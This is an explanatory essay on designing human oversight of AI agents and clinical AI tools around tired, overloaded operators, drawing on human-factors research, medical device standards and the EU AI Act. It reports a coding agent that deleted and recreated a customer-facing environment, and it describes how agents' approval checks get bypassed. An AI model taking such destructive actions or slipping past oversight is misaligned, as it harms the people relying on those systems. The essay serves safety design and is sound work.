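# Designing AI oversight around the foreseeable errors and misuse of tired, overloaded operators

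## What AI operators do, and how fatigue and overload affect them

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch an AI system and step in when its output or next action looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The operator is the person an organisation assigns, or simply leaves, to approve, check or stop what the system does. That person is often tired, interrupted or behind with other work. Researchers in aviation, process control and medicine have studied what people do in that state for about eighty years, and much of it is predictable, so developers can design for it.

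### Three oversight jobs

A software developer may work with a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes code, edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A command that lists the contents of a folder can look much like one that wipes a database. These approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, and users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 the company replaced most prompts with an automated check by default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

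This developer was not hired as an overseer, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences.

A clinician overseeing an AI tool has backup that a developer working alone lacks. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides on treatment under time pressure. A mistake can leave a bleed untreated or lead to an intervention the patient never needed. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance.

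An analyst who triages AI alerts works from a queue. In a security team, for instance, an AI system scans log-ins and network traffic and flags whatever looks suspicious. The analyst closes each alert, investigates it or passes it to a colleague. New alerts arrive while the analyst is still busy with the last one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems in which many AI agents interact.

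The source of time pressure differs between these jobs. In medicine and security, it comes from patients and attackers, who do not wait. A coding agent usually waits for the developer's answer, so the pressure comes from the developer's wish to get on with the work. This pressure grows as agents become more capable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes command-by-command review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

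### Overload, tiredness and misplaced trust

In everyday speech, "fatigue" can mean almost any problem a busy or tired operator has. It is useful to distinguish five separate conditions, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another or may make it worse.

Workload is the amount and difficulty of the work a person must do in a given time. A developer who supervises three agents while writing code has a high workload even when well rested. Adding a computer assistant does not always lower it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cites a study in which performance got worse with computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another experiment she cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator. Designers can reduce overload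 by giving operators fewer or simpler decisions, or by adding people to make them, but these remedies can go too far. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association, warns designers against automating so much that the user becomes bored.

Fatigue, in the narrow sense, is a reduced ability or willingness to perform after long work or lost sleep. It outlasts the load that caused it, so an operator can still be tired on a quiet morning after a hard night. In *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, Strigini and Gadala (2020) discuss an example based on the guidance to IEC 62366, the international usability standard for medical devices. A user ignores a warning label about disconnecting the patient's tube before switching the device off. The guidance attributes this to an interface that didn't require confirmation. Strigini and Gadala suggest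 another possible cause, which is that the user is tired at the end of a long procedure and overlooks how much the step matters. Rest and shorter shifts reduce tiredness. Strigini and Gadala also propose redesigning the device so that the order of the two operations no longer matters, which protects the patient even when the user is tired.

A rested operator with almost nothing to do can still miss the one event that matters. Psychologists call this decline of attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge, drawing on Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, says that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens for only about half an hour. An engineer who watches an agent's activity log scroll past during an overnight data transfer is in this position, and cutting the workload further would not help. Bainbridge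 recommends leaving the monitoring to an automatic alarm with a sound signal. The traditional alternative, making operators keep a written log, works poorly because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour figure comes from watching displays, so it may not hold for approval prompts, which require a response.

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts or prompts as they accumulate. Despite the name, it comes from learning as much as from tiredness, since someone who has seen a hundred false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Strigini and Gadala discuss another case from the same guidance, in which a user disregards a warning symbol and lets a portable device run out of battery. The guidance attributes this to a symbol that did not attract enough attention, which implies that the warning should be brighter or louder.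 But if the user had learned from earlier warnings to ignore the symbol, a louder one could make the problem worse. Reducing the number of alerts and improving their targeting and timing helps. Mitchell and colleagues call the same pattern among users of AI agents "approval fatigue".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. For example, a radiologist may pass quickly over a scan because the AI tool flagged nothing. Users may also stop looking at a heart monitor because they trust its alarm, then miss a dangerous rise because somebody set the alarm limit too high. Strigini and Gadala cite a review of medical devices which suggested that a group of such effects affected as many as 6–11% of user decisions. One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Greater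 accuracy relieves alert fatigue but can deepen automation bias, because people are tempted to depend completely on a very reliable alarm.

Operators who are overloaded, exhausted, numb to prompts or sincerely convinced all tend to click the same button at an approval prompt, and the log shows "approved" in each case. A developer therefore cannot tell from a high approval rate alone which remedy to use, or whether anything is wrong, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

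### From "user error" to "use error"

When one of those clicks does damage, the inquiry may go no further than the person who clicked. *Unreliable numbers*, an article on error and design, observes that inquiries typically stop at a human operator and name "human error" as the root cause. Device logs can encourage this, because when a device mishandles a user's attempt to correct a slip, its log records the mishandled result as the user's instruction.

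Military psychologists in the United States began to look further into pilots' errors during the Second World War. Alphonse Chapanis interviewed pilots who had crashed B-17 and B-25 bombers, then inspected the cockpits. According to UX Magazine's *Pilot error Chapanis and the shape of things to come*, he found two identical toggle switches side by side, one for the landing gear and one for the flaps. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) summarises their conclusion that what others had called pilot error was a gap between assumptions about how people should do the work and how they actually did it. A companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), collected 270 accounts of misread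 instruments to find better ways to design them. Accounts like these cannot give an error rate, since they depend on what pilots remembered and chose to report, but they did show which controls and dials people confused.

Medicine came to the idea later. The psychologist James Reason distinguished a person approach, which blames the individual closest to the error, from a system approach, which considers all the contributing conditions. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare design, stresses that under Reason's system approach, errors are to be expected even in the best organisations. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* says the person approach still dominates healthcare, and notes that blaming individuals is easier and more emotionally satisfying than targeting institutions.

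The vocabulary changed in 1995, when William Hyman argued in a trade-magazine editorial that the issue was "use" error, not "user" error. In *Medical Device Use-Safety* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, gave manufacturers guidance on including human factors in risk management. The FDA's page on incident reporting, *Human Factors*, explains that a use error may stem from a poorly designed device or from a situation that promoted incorrect use. An article on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, reports that human factors were at issue in 810 of 1,573 device recalls between January 2006 and May 2008, though it defines human factors broadly enough to include software malfunctions.

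IEC 62366 also adopted the new term, "use error", which it defines roughly as an act or omission that leads to a result other than the maker intended or the user expected. The accompanying guidance calls it "inappropriate to blame the user when problems occur". Strigini and Gadala welcome the change but think it has shifted the blame to the designer of the user interface. A standard that focuses on screens, labels and alarm tones may lead designers to neglect causes that no screen can fix, such as a false-alarm rate so high that people learn to ignore the device. An AI developer could make the same mistake by improving the wording of an approval prompt without addressing the fact that it appears two hundred times a day.

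The software industry still uses the older phrase, "user error". In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that the agent deleted and recreated the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon rejects the story. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool could have caused the same thing. However, its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which changes the system of work and not just the user. Neither account covers whether anyone was tired or which prompts they saw, so the case is evidence about how organisations assign blame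 but not about fatigue.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Fixing the switches and prompts doesn't settle what job the operator has, which was Bainbridge's subject. Writing about process industries such as chemical plants, with examples from the flight deck, Bainbridge described designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them by automating whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

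An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that automation has left unused. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after long monitoring may overshoot and oscillate around the target as an inexperienced operator would. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Even an operator with fresh skills doesn't know the current state of the process when first called in. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm must act on minimal information. By then something has usually gone wrong, and the situation demands unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average at this point.

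Monitoring has another difficulty besides the half-hour limit. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no person can check its decisions in real time. The monitor can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what standard the monitor should apply. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

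*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper, more than forty years old, that reasons from other people's experiments. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It also identified a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures.

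Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and claim, more pointedly, that oversight degrades the overseer. The evidence for agents is still thin, consisting of early studies and developers' own reports of drifting attention. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired operator approves quickly, the company counts the approval as success, and further training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

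The comparison with Bainbridge's plant operator is imperfect because that operator seldom has to act, while a developer using a coding agent has to act all day. Bainbridge thought frequent alarms would at least keep operators in practice, since responding to them means controlling the process and thinking about it. Clicking "approve" gives little practice of that kind. The rare event for the developer is a dangerous command among many routine ones, so the job combines the monotony of monitoring with frequent interruptions.

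### The person at the end of a long day of prompts

A prudent developer would assume that even a careful, well-trained operator who has been answering prompts since the morning has a deadline, has approved nearly everything so far without ill effect, only half remembers what the agent did an hour ago, and will probably approve the next prompt too. In Anthropic's own controlled study, people stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

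Operators can catch faults as well as cause them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the discipline treats variation in human performance as a liability to control, even though few of the discipline's own solutions would work without that variation. Bainbridge also ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. The developer who approves the eightieth prompt without checking it may also be the only person who would notice, given ten minutes and a reason to look, that the agent is working on the wrong database. A design has to allow for both the lapses and the problem solving, and its designer must first decide which of the operator's possible actions the design is responsible for.

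## Deciding which operator behaviour the design must cover

Medical device makers face this decision with every product, and two international standards guide them. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, which means designing a device so that people can use it safely. ISO 14971 covers managing all of a device's risks. AI developers outside medicine have no duty to follow either standard, but the definitions apply well to AI oversight, and people in the device industry have already argued about the awkward cases.

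### Normal use, abnormal use and foreseeable misuse

The amended edition of IEC 62366-1, IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020), divides use into normal and abnormal. Its scope clause equates normal use with correct use plus use error. A nurse who presses the wrong button while trying to follow the instructions is therefore using the device normally, and the manufacturer must assess and reduce the risk of that error. The manufacturer can also use the standard's process to identify risks from abnormal use, but the process does not cover assessing or reducing them.

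The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, finds three conditions in the definition of abnormal use: the user consciously acts or refrains from acting, the act violates normal use, and it is "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk control by the ...". IEC's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Such misuse can be deliberate or accidental. The standard has no category of abnormal use. The Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a single-use lancet for blood samples with family members, although the instructions forbid it. Its example of unforeseeable misuse is a surgeon who uses a disposable scalpel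 made for general surgery in experimental micro-neurosurgery.

The two standards sort behaviour by different criteria, so their categories overlap. Both cover predictable use errors, but only ISO 14971 covers predictable abnormal use, such as the shared lancet in the Johner Institute's reading. Agarwal (2023), in *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, points to a diagram in the 2020 edition of IEC 62366-1 that places only the use-error part of foreseeable misuse inside the usability process. Many manufacturers still address foreseeable misuse only by following IEC 62366-1, which Agarwal considers a significant gap. In one of Agarwal's examples, the FDA warned that surgeons were increasingly using surgical mesh in breast surgery, for which it had cleared no mesh product. The surgeons meant no harm and were exercising professional judgement, and a study of how easily they could handle the mesh would not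 have revealed the problem.

An AI company could leave the same gap by studying only its approval dialog. It might learn that developers understand the dialog well, but it might never ask whether customers will connect an agent meant for test data to a live database.

### Whether a better interface could have prevented the act

The condition about further reasonable control does the most to limit what a manufacturer can dismiss as abnormal use. Under this condition, a company can't just print a warning in the manual and treat everyone who ignores it as an abnormal user. The company must also show that it had no reasonable improvement left to make, so the interface designer can still be responsible when an operator knowingly breaks a rule.

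The Johner Institute calls the reason for including this condition "a secret of the standards committees", but suggests that the condition may reflect the final responsibility of the user or of the organisation that bought the device. A simpler explanation is that a standard for designing interfaces should cover whatever problems interfaces can fix. This fits IEC's statement in the introduction that manufacturers can control some forms of incorrect use and not others.

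On this reading, how an act is classified can change as technology improves. When a coding agent could only ask about every command or about none, its maker could plausibly argue that it could do nothing more to stop people from clicking through the prompts. That argument is harder to make now that an automated check can screen most commands first.

The condition also applies only to the user interface. Calling an act abnormal may end the interface designer's duty, but the company may still have other ways to prevent the harm. For example, no dialog box will stop a developer who is determined to let an agent delete a database, but the company can prevent the deletion by using a database account without delete permission.

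### The FDA's narrower usage

According to an article in Medtec China, the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors limits "abnormal use" to abuse or sabotage of a device that is beyond reasonable control. The IEC's term covers any deliberate violation of normal use that further reasonable interface control could not prevent, so the two differ mainly over shortcuts taken in good faith. Suppose a nurse skips a confirmation step to reach the next patient sooner, and the manufacturer has no other reasonable way to prevent this. The manufacturer could call the act abnormal under the IEC's definition. Under the FDA's usage, as the article describes it, the manufacturer still has to consider the risk because the nurse has not abused or sabotaged the device.

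The article also argues that IEC's 2015 definitions left a gap between normal and abnormal use, to which manufacturers could assign inconvenient cases. In one example, a cardiologist who has worked for 12 hours straight treats an irregular heartbeat with a device that destroys small areas of heart tissue. The cardiologist sets the energy too high and permanently damages the patient's heart. This is not abnormal use, because the error was unintentional. The article says it is not normal use either, because such a setting contradicts accepted practice. In another example, a patient's relative changes the settings on a ventilator, knowing that only a technologist should. User logins would have prevented this, so it can't be abnormal use, but it hardly looks normal.

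The cardiologist set the wrong energy by accident, which is plainly a use error, whether or not the cardiologist was tired. IEC's scope clause counts use errors as normal use, so this case needs no new category. The relative's case is harder because the relative did exactly what they meant to do, which is not an "error" in the everyday sense. IEC's definition of use error is broad enough to cover it, since it includes results that the manufacturer did not intend, but a manufacturer could easily read the definition differently.

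The article proposes dropping the term "normal use" and redefining abnormal use as abuse. IEC's 2020 amendment kept the term and the broader definition of abnormal use. For an AI developer, the FDA's usage is the safer starting point, because when overloaded operators break rules, they usually do it to save time.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

An older scheme, associated with James Reason, sorts unsafe acts by what went wrong in the person's thinking. A slip is a failure of attention, as when a developer means to press "deny" but presses "approve". A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to turn a check back on after a test. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. For example, a developer might approve a script believing it will run on the test database when it will run on the live one. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule,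 often to save time and usually without meaning to cause harm.

The usability standard classified errors along these lines until 2015, when IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* replaced the earlier edition and dropped the classification. One reason, according to the Johner Institute, was that the categories were not always clear or helpful. For example, a user might enter a laboratory value in millimoles per litre when the device expects milligrams per decilitre. This counted as a failure of attention if the user did not look properly, but as a mistake if the user did not know that the units differed. Such cases often led to long discussions, even though the wrong value and the danger to the patient were the same.

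The cause of an error can also be hard to identify with approval prompts. A developer who approves a command that deletes a folder and everything in it may have overlooked the crucial option or not known what it meant. Nobody can tell which from the log, but a dialog showing how many files the command will delete would help in both cases.

The Johner Institute concedes that the remedies may differ. Teaching people what the option means helps those who did not know, but does little for someone who knew and was too tired to notice it. The older scheme therefore still helps designers choose a remedy. It helps less in deciding whether the design must cover the behaviour, because slips, lapses and mistakes all count as use errors, and it is unclear only whether violations do.

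### Three questions applied to six behaviours

Together, the standards suggest asking whether any operator action was deliberate, whether it was predictable, and whether a better design could have prevented it.

If the act was accidental and predictable, it is a use error and the design must cover it. The interface designer is also responsible for a deliberate, predictable act if a reasonable change to the interface would have prevented it. If no such change exists, the act is abnormal use, and the company should look for controls outside the interface, such as narrower permissions or a second approver. An act that nobody could have predicted needs no control in advance, but the company should record it if it happens, because it is predictable from then on. The answers go into the use-related risk analysis, the table that matches each task with its possible errors, harms and controls.

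| Behaviour | Deliberate? | Predictable? | Could a better interface prevent it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving without reading | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Use error in most products |
| Misreading a command | No | Yes | Often | Use error |
| Approving in the wrong window | No | Yes | Usually | Use error |
| Creating a broad "always allow" rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foreseeable misuse that the interface must cover |
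| Switching checks off to meet a deadline | Yes | Yes | Depends on the product | Foreseeable misuse; contested whether abnormal |
| Sabotage | Yes | In general terms | No | Abnormal use |

Misreading a command and approving a request in the wrong window are easy to classify as errors the design must cover. A developer with three agents running in three similar windows will sooner or later approve a request in one while thinking about another, much as the bomber pilots confused their identical switches. The developer may have needed to look more carefully, but that doesn't change the classification. Showing the project and machine names in each prompt and making live systems look different from test systems are reasonable changes to the interface.

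Approving a prompt without reading it is harder to classify. It could reasonably be called abnormal use, because the prompt is safety information that the developer ignores, and IEC lists deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use. A company might add that it cannot force anybody to read.

However, after hundreds of harmless prompts the click may have become a habit that involves no real decision, which makes it closer to a slip. Even a developer who consciously skips the text meets only part of the definition of abnormal use, which also requires that the company has no reasonable improvements left to make. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check, so at least one improvement was available. Use error is therefore the better classification for any product that asks about large numbers of harmless actions. The case for abnormal use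 is stronger if an operator approves without looking when a product interrupts once a month to state plainly that the next step will erase customer records.

A broad "always allow" rule lets an agent run a whole class of commands without asking again. Even if creating such a rule isn't misuse, because the maker offered the option, the result may differ from what the developer expected. A developer tired of approving harmless status checks in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, might allow every command that begins with "git". That rule also permits a forced upload that overwrites colleagues' work. Some experienced developers will understand this and accept the risk, so the act is not always an error in the everyday sense. The maker can still reasonably control the act by offering a narrower rule by default, making rules expire, and asking about destructive commands whatever the rule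 allows.

### The silenced alarm and the disabled check

The Johner Institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who deliberately disables a ventilator's safety alarms because they are distracting. A defender of this classification can add that the manufacturer cannot simply remove the ability to silence alarms, since staff need quiet while they treat the patient and technicians need to service the machine. Anyone with service access could probably get around a lock.

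But if the alarms were distracting because they often sounded for no good reason, the manufacturer could have reduced the false alarms. It could also have made the alarms turn back on after a few minutes, or displayed a warning at the nurses' station while they were off. If any of these measures was reasonable and missing, the technician's act was not beyond further control, so it does not meet the definition it is meant to illustrate. The Johner Institute does not say which measures the ventilator already had, so it is unclear whether the example fits. Either way, the act is predictable, so ISO 14971 still requires the manufacturer to deal with it.

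Switching off an agent's checks to meet a deadline is, like many clinical workarounds, a deliberate shortcut past a safety step to get the work done. The agent's maker can argue that a setting without approval prompts has legitimate uses. It may be sensible on a disposable machine that holds no valuable data and has no access to other systems. But the developer chose the setting, probably after reading a warning, and used it where it wasn't appropriate.

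But a maker that provides a simple switch knows that people under pressure will use it. It can restrict the setting to isolated machines, turn the checks back on when the session ends, or let the customer's administrators lock the setting. It is premature to call the behaviour abnormal until the maker has taken such steps. If a developer then installs a modified copy of the program to escape the lock, that is a much better example of abnormal use. Even then, the company can protect its live systems by denying the agent's account access to them.

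Sabotage is abnormal use under both the IEC and FDA definitions. CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a European guide for standards writers, reaches a similar result by a different test. It describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as lawful use in good faith, whether or not the user departs from the instructions on purpose. Use in bad faith is abuse, which manufacturers generally do not have to plan for. The guide makes an exception for some fields, including security, which matters for AI agents because they often have access to company systems. A clearer prompt will not deter an operator who wants to cause damage, so protection has to come from limited permissions, a second approver and records that the operator cannot alter.

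### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes foreseeable misuse a legal matter for some AI systems. *Article 3* defines it as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition is partly circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. Its reference to other AI systems goes beyond ISO 14971 and would cover, for example, a developer who sets up a second agent to answer the first one's approval prompts.

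The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions and advertising. If a provider advertises an agent as suitable for running ten sessions at once, that workload is arguably part of the intended purpose, and the provider would struggle to describe the resulting hasty approvals as misuse.

In the Act, "operator" refers to providers, deployers, importers and the like. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally. The person who oversees the system is a "natural person" to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

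Articles 9, 14 and 26 contain the main duties, which apply to high-risk systems:

- **Article 9** requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. This resembles IEC's condition about reasonable control, except that it is not confined to the user interface.
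- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.
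- **Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

None of these articles mentions fatigue or workload. But careless approval at the end of a long day is foreseeable human behaviour on any ordinary reading, so a provider that ignores it has an incomplete risk assessment. The division of duties also makes practical sense, because the provider controls how often the system requires approval, while the deployer controls shifts, staffing and deadlines. Under Article 14, a provider could specify a maximum number of decisions per hour and leave the deployer to organise the work within that limit.

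The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest part of the list, because a provider can't supply awareness the way it can supply a stop button. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians used MRI scans to diagnose torn knee ligaments. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer also points out that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, whereas a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained someone.

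It is also unclear how to prove that oversight is "effective". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete and testable standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. They mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one possible checklist requirement. The technical standards meant to settle such details are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

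Largely because of these delays, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26 unchanged. These articles now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for employment decisions and creditworthiness. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

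Systems already on the market before these dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The regulation allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for some Annex I products, possibly including medical devices, where other EU law gives equal or better protection. This power does not extend to Article 26, so the deployer's duty to assign suitable people would remain.

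Of the jobs considered so far, the clinician's is the most likely to come under these rules, because an AI tool that flags bleeding on CT scans may well be a high-risk medical product. An ordinary coding agent is probably not high-risk, since Annex III does not list writing software as a use. Its maker can still use the definitions as a design method, without a legal duty to apply them.

### How far "foreseeable" extends

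Critics can object that "foreseeable" has no clear limit, because an imaginative designer can foresee almost anything, and almost anything seems foreseeable after an accident. Agarwal notes that what counts as reasonable or predictable may also differ between markets. The Johner Institute agrees that there is no sharp boundary, but it distinguishes the foreseeable from the merely conceivable and treats the probability of an act as crucial.

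It also offers the simple rule that any act which has occurred once is reasonably foreseeable. A manufacturer with a report of a shared lancet on file therefore cannot claim that nobody could have imagined it. But the rule seems too strict if it means that every recorded act deserves the same attention. With millions of users, almost every kind of behaviour will eventually occur, and even the surgeon's use of an unsuitable scalpel would become foreseeable after a single report. The rule works better as a test for whether to list an act as a risk. Designers can then decide how much effort to spend on it based on how likely it is to recur and how much harm it could do.

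The rule also does not work in reverse, because an act can be foreseeable even if nobody has reported it. The Johner Institute itself warns against confusing what a manufacturer failed to anticipate with what it could not have anticipated. Careless approvals are especially unlikely to be reported, since most of the approved commands are harmless. But an AI company that logs every decision can see that people approve nearly everything, often within a second or two, and would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen careless approvals.

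The 2026 amendments to the AI Act similarly require providers to anticipate misuse and respond to it, but only where generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent is a foreseeable result of a system's design. Providers of these systems must have safeguards that take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse and must correct "observed or reported misuse". The rule has applied since 2 December 2026.

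In their guide for standards writers, CEN and CENELEC list where to look for foreseeable misuse: past use of the same or a similar product, accident information, and knowledge of common human behaviour. The company behind a new AI agent has no accident record of its own, so it has to start with similar products and research on people at work.

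## Finding which working conditions raise error rates: evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are a good source of research on which working conditions raise error rates. Doctors and nurses make serious decisions while tired, busy and interrupted, and a specialist can check many of those decisions afterwards. The findings can help a developer choose which working conditions to include in a use-related risk analysis and recreate in a test, but they contradict each other more than the familiar advice about rest and distraction suggests.

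### Emergency physicians in Sydney

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, measured several working conditions at once. Observers shadowed 36 physicians for 120 hours in a teaching hospital's emergency department and recorded every task and interruption. A pharmacist who had not seen these records then checked the physicians' prescriptions. The 28 physicians who prescribed during the study wrote 239 medication orders containing 208 errors. Of these errors, 181 were legal or procedural, such as an unapproved abbreviation, and 27 were clinical, such as a wrong dose or a drug unsuited to the patient's other illness.

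When interrupted while prescribing, the physicians made clinical errors at 2.82 times the rate of uninterrupted prescribing. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.23 to 6.49. The rate of procedural errors hardly changed (1.08 times). The researchers suggest that choosing the right drug takes thought and is easy to disrupt, whereas writing the correct abbreviation is almost automatic.

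Multitasking, such as typing while answering a question, was associated with 86% more procedural errors. The estimated increase in clinical errors was similar, at 91%, but it was not statistically significant because the study had only 27 clinical errors.

Physicians who reported sleeping less than usual, 5.6 hours on average, made clinical errors at 16 times the rate of those who reported sleeping their normal amount. This striking result is probably the study's least reliable, because only 11 observation sessions followed a short night and the confidence interval runs from about 5 to 56. The same statistical model puts the clinical error rate of the most junior doctors at 56 times that of consultants, with an interval from 4 to 761. There were evidently too few errors for the model to separate the effects of so many factors. Short sleep probably matters, but the figure of 16 is too uncertain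 to use in a calculation.

The paper also reports that workload had no effect, but its evidence for this is limited. It measured workload as the ratio of patients to doctors across the whole department, weighted by urgency, which did not show how much any one physician had to do. The researchers also kept a variable in the model only if it changed the estimated effect of interruptions or multitasking by more than 10%. Workload did not, so they dropped it, and the paper gives no estimate of its effect. This result shows that workload did not distort the other estimates, but it doesn't directly test whether workload causes errors.

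Shan, Shang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, which relied on nurses' own ratings of their workload. They observed nurses updating patient records during 145 shifts, counted 2,871 interruptions and 158 errors or near errors, and found a link between mental workload and performance. However, the nurses rated their workload after finishing, so those who had made mistakes may have remembered the work as harder. One of the questionnaire's six scales is also a rating of how well the task went, so part of the link is built into the measure.

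Westbrook and colleagues studied one department on day shifts, and 94% of the errors they found were minor or insignificant. They also had no control over who was interrupted and when. A physician with a complicated patient may get more questions from colleagues and also find the prescription harder to get right. In that case, interruptions would appear to cause errors that came from the patient's complexity.

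### Experiments on interruptions

An experiment avoids that problem by choosing at random whom to interrupt. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues ran three experiments in which trainee doctors in Saudi Arabia read cases on a computer and typed a diagnosis.

The first experiment had 42 participants. A word puzzle or anagram interrupted some cases after 15 seconds, and then the whole case reappeared. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.88 with interruptions and 0.91 without.

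The researchers suspected that this was too easy, so in the second experiment, with 78 participants, they made the interruptions resemble hospital work. Halfway through a case, for example, an intern might ask about another patient. Interrupted participants had to write an answer and could not return to the first half of the case. Accuracy was 0.95 with interruptions and 0.94 without, but the interrupted group took 699 seconds per case, compared with 505 for the uninterrupted group.

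The third experiment added time pressure by showing its 30 participants progress bars and messages that they were falling behind, whatever their actual speed. The interrupted group still scored slightly higher, 0.42 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was not significant. Alajaji and colleagues cite only one earlier experiment of this kind in medicine, by Monteiro and colleagues, which also found that interruptions slowed doctors down without making them less accurate.

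These experiments tested whether people can resume a task after an interruption. A coding agent's approval prompt is usually the interruption itself, and the developer has to judge it before returning to their own work. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, Soares, Price and colleagues (2018) tested a similar arrangement with 35 emergency physicians. The physicians watched videos about patients they would later have to remember. Every minute, the video stopped for a test result from an unrelated patient, often an electrocardiogram (ECG), and they had 15 seconds to decide whether it needed action.

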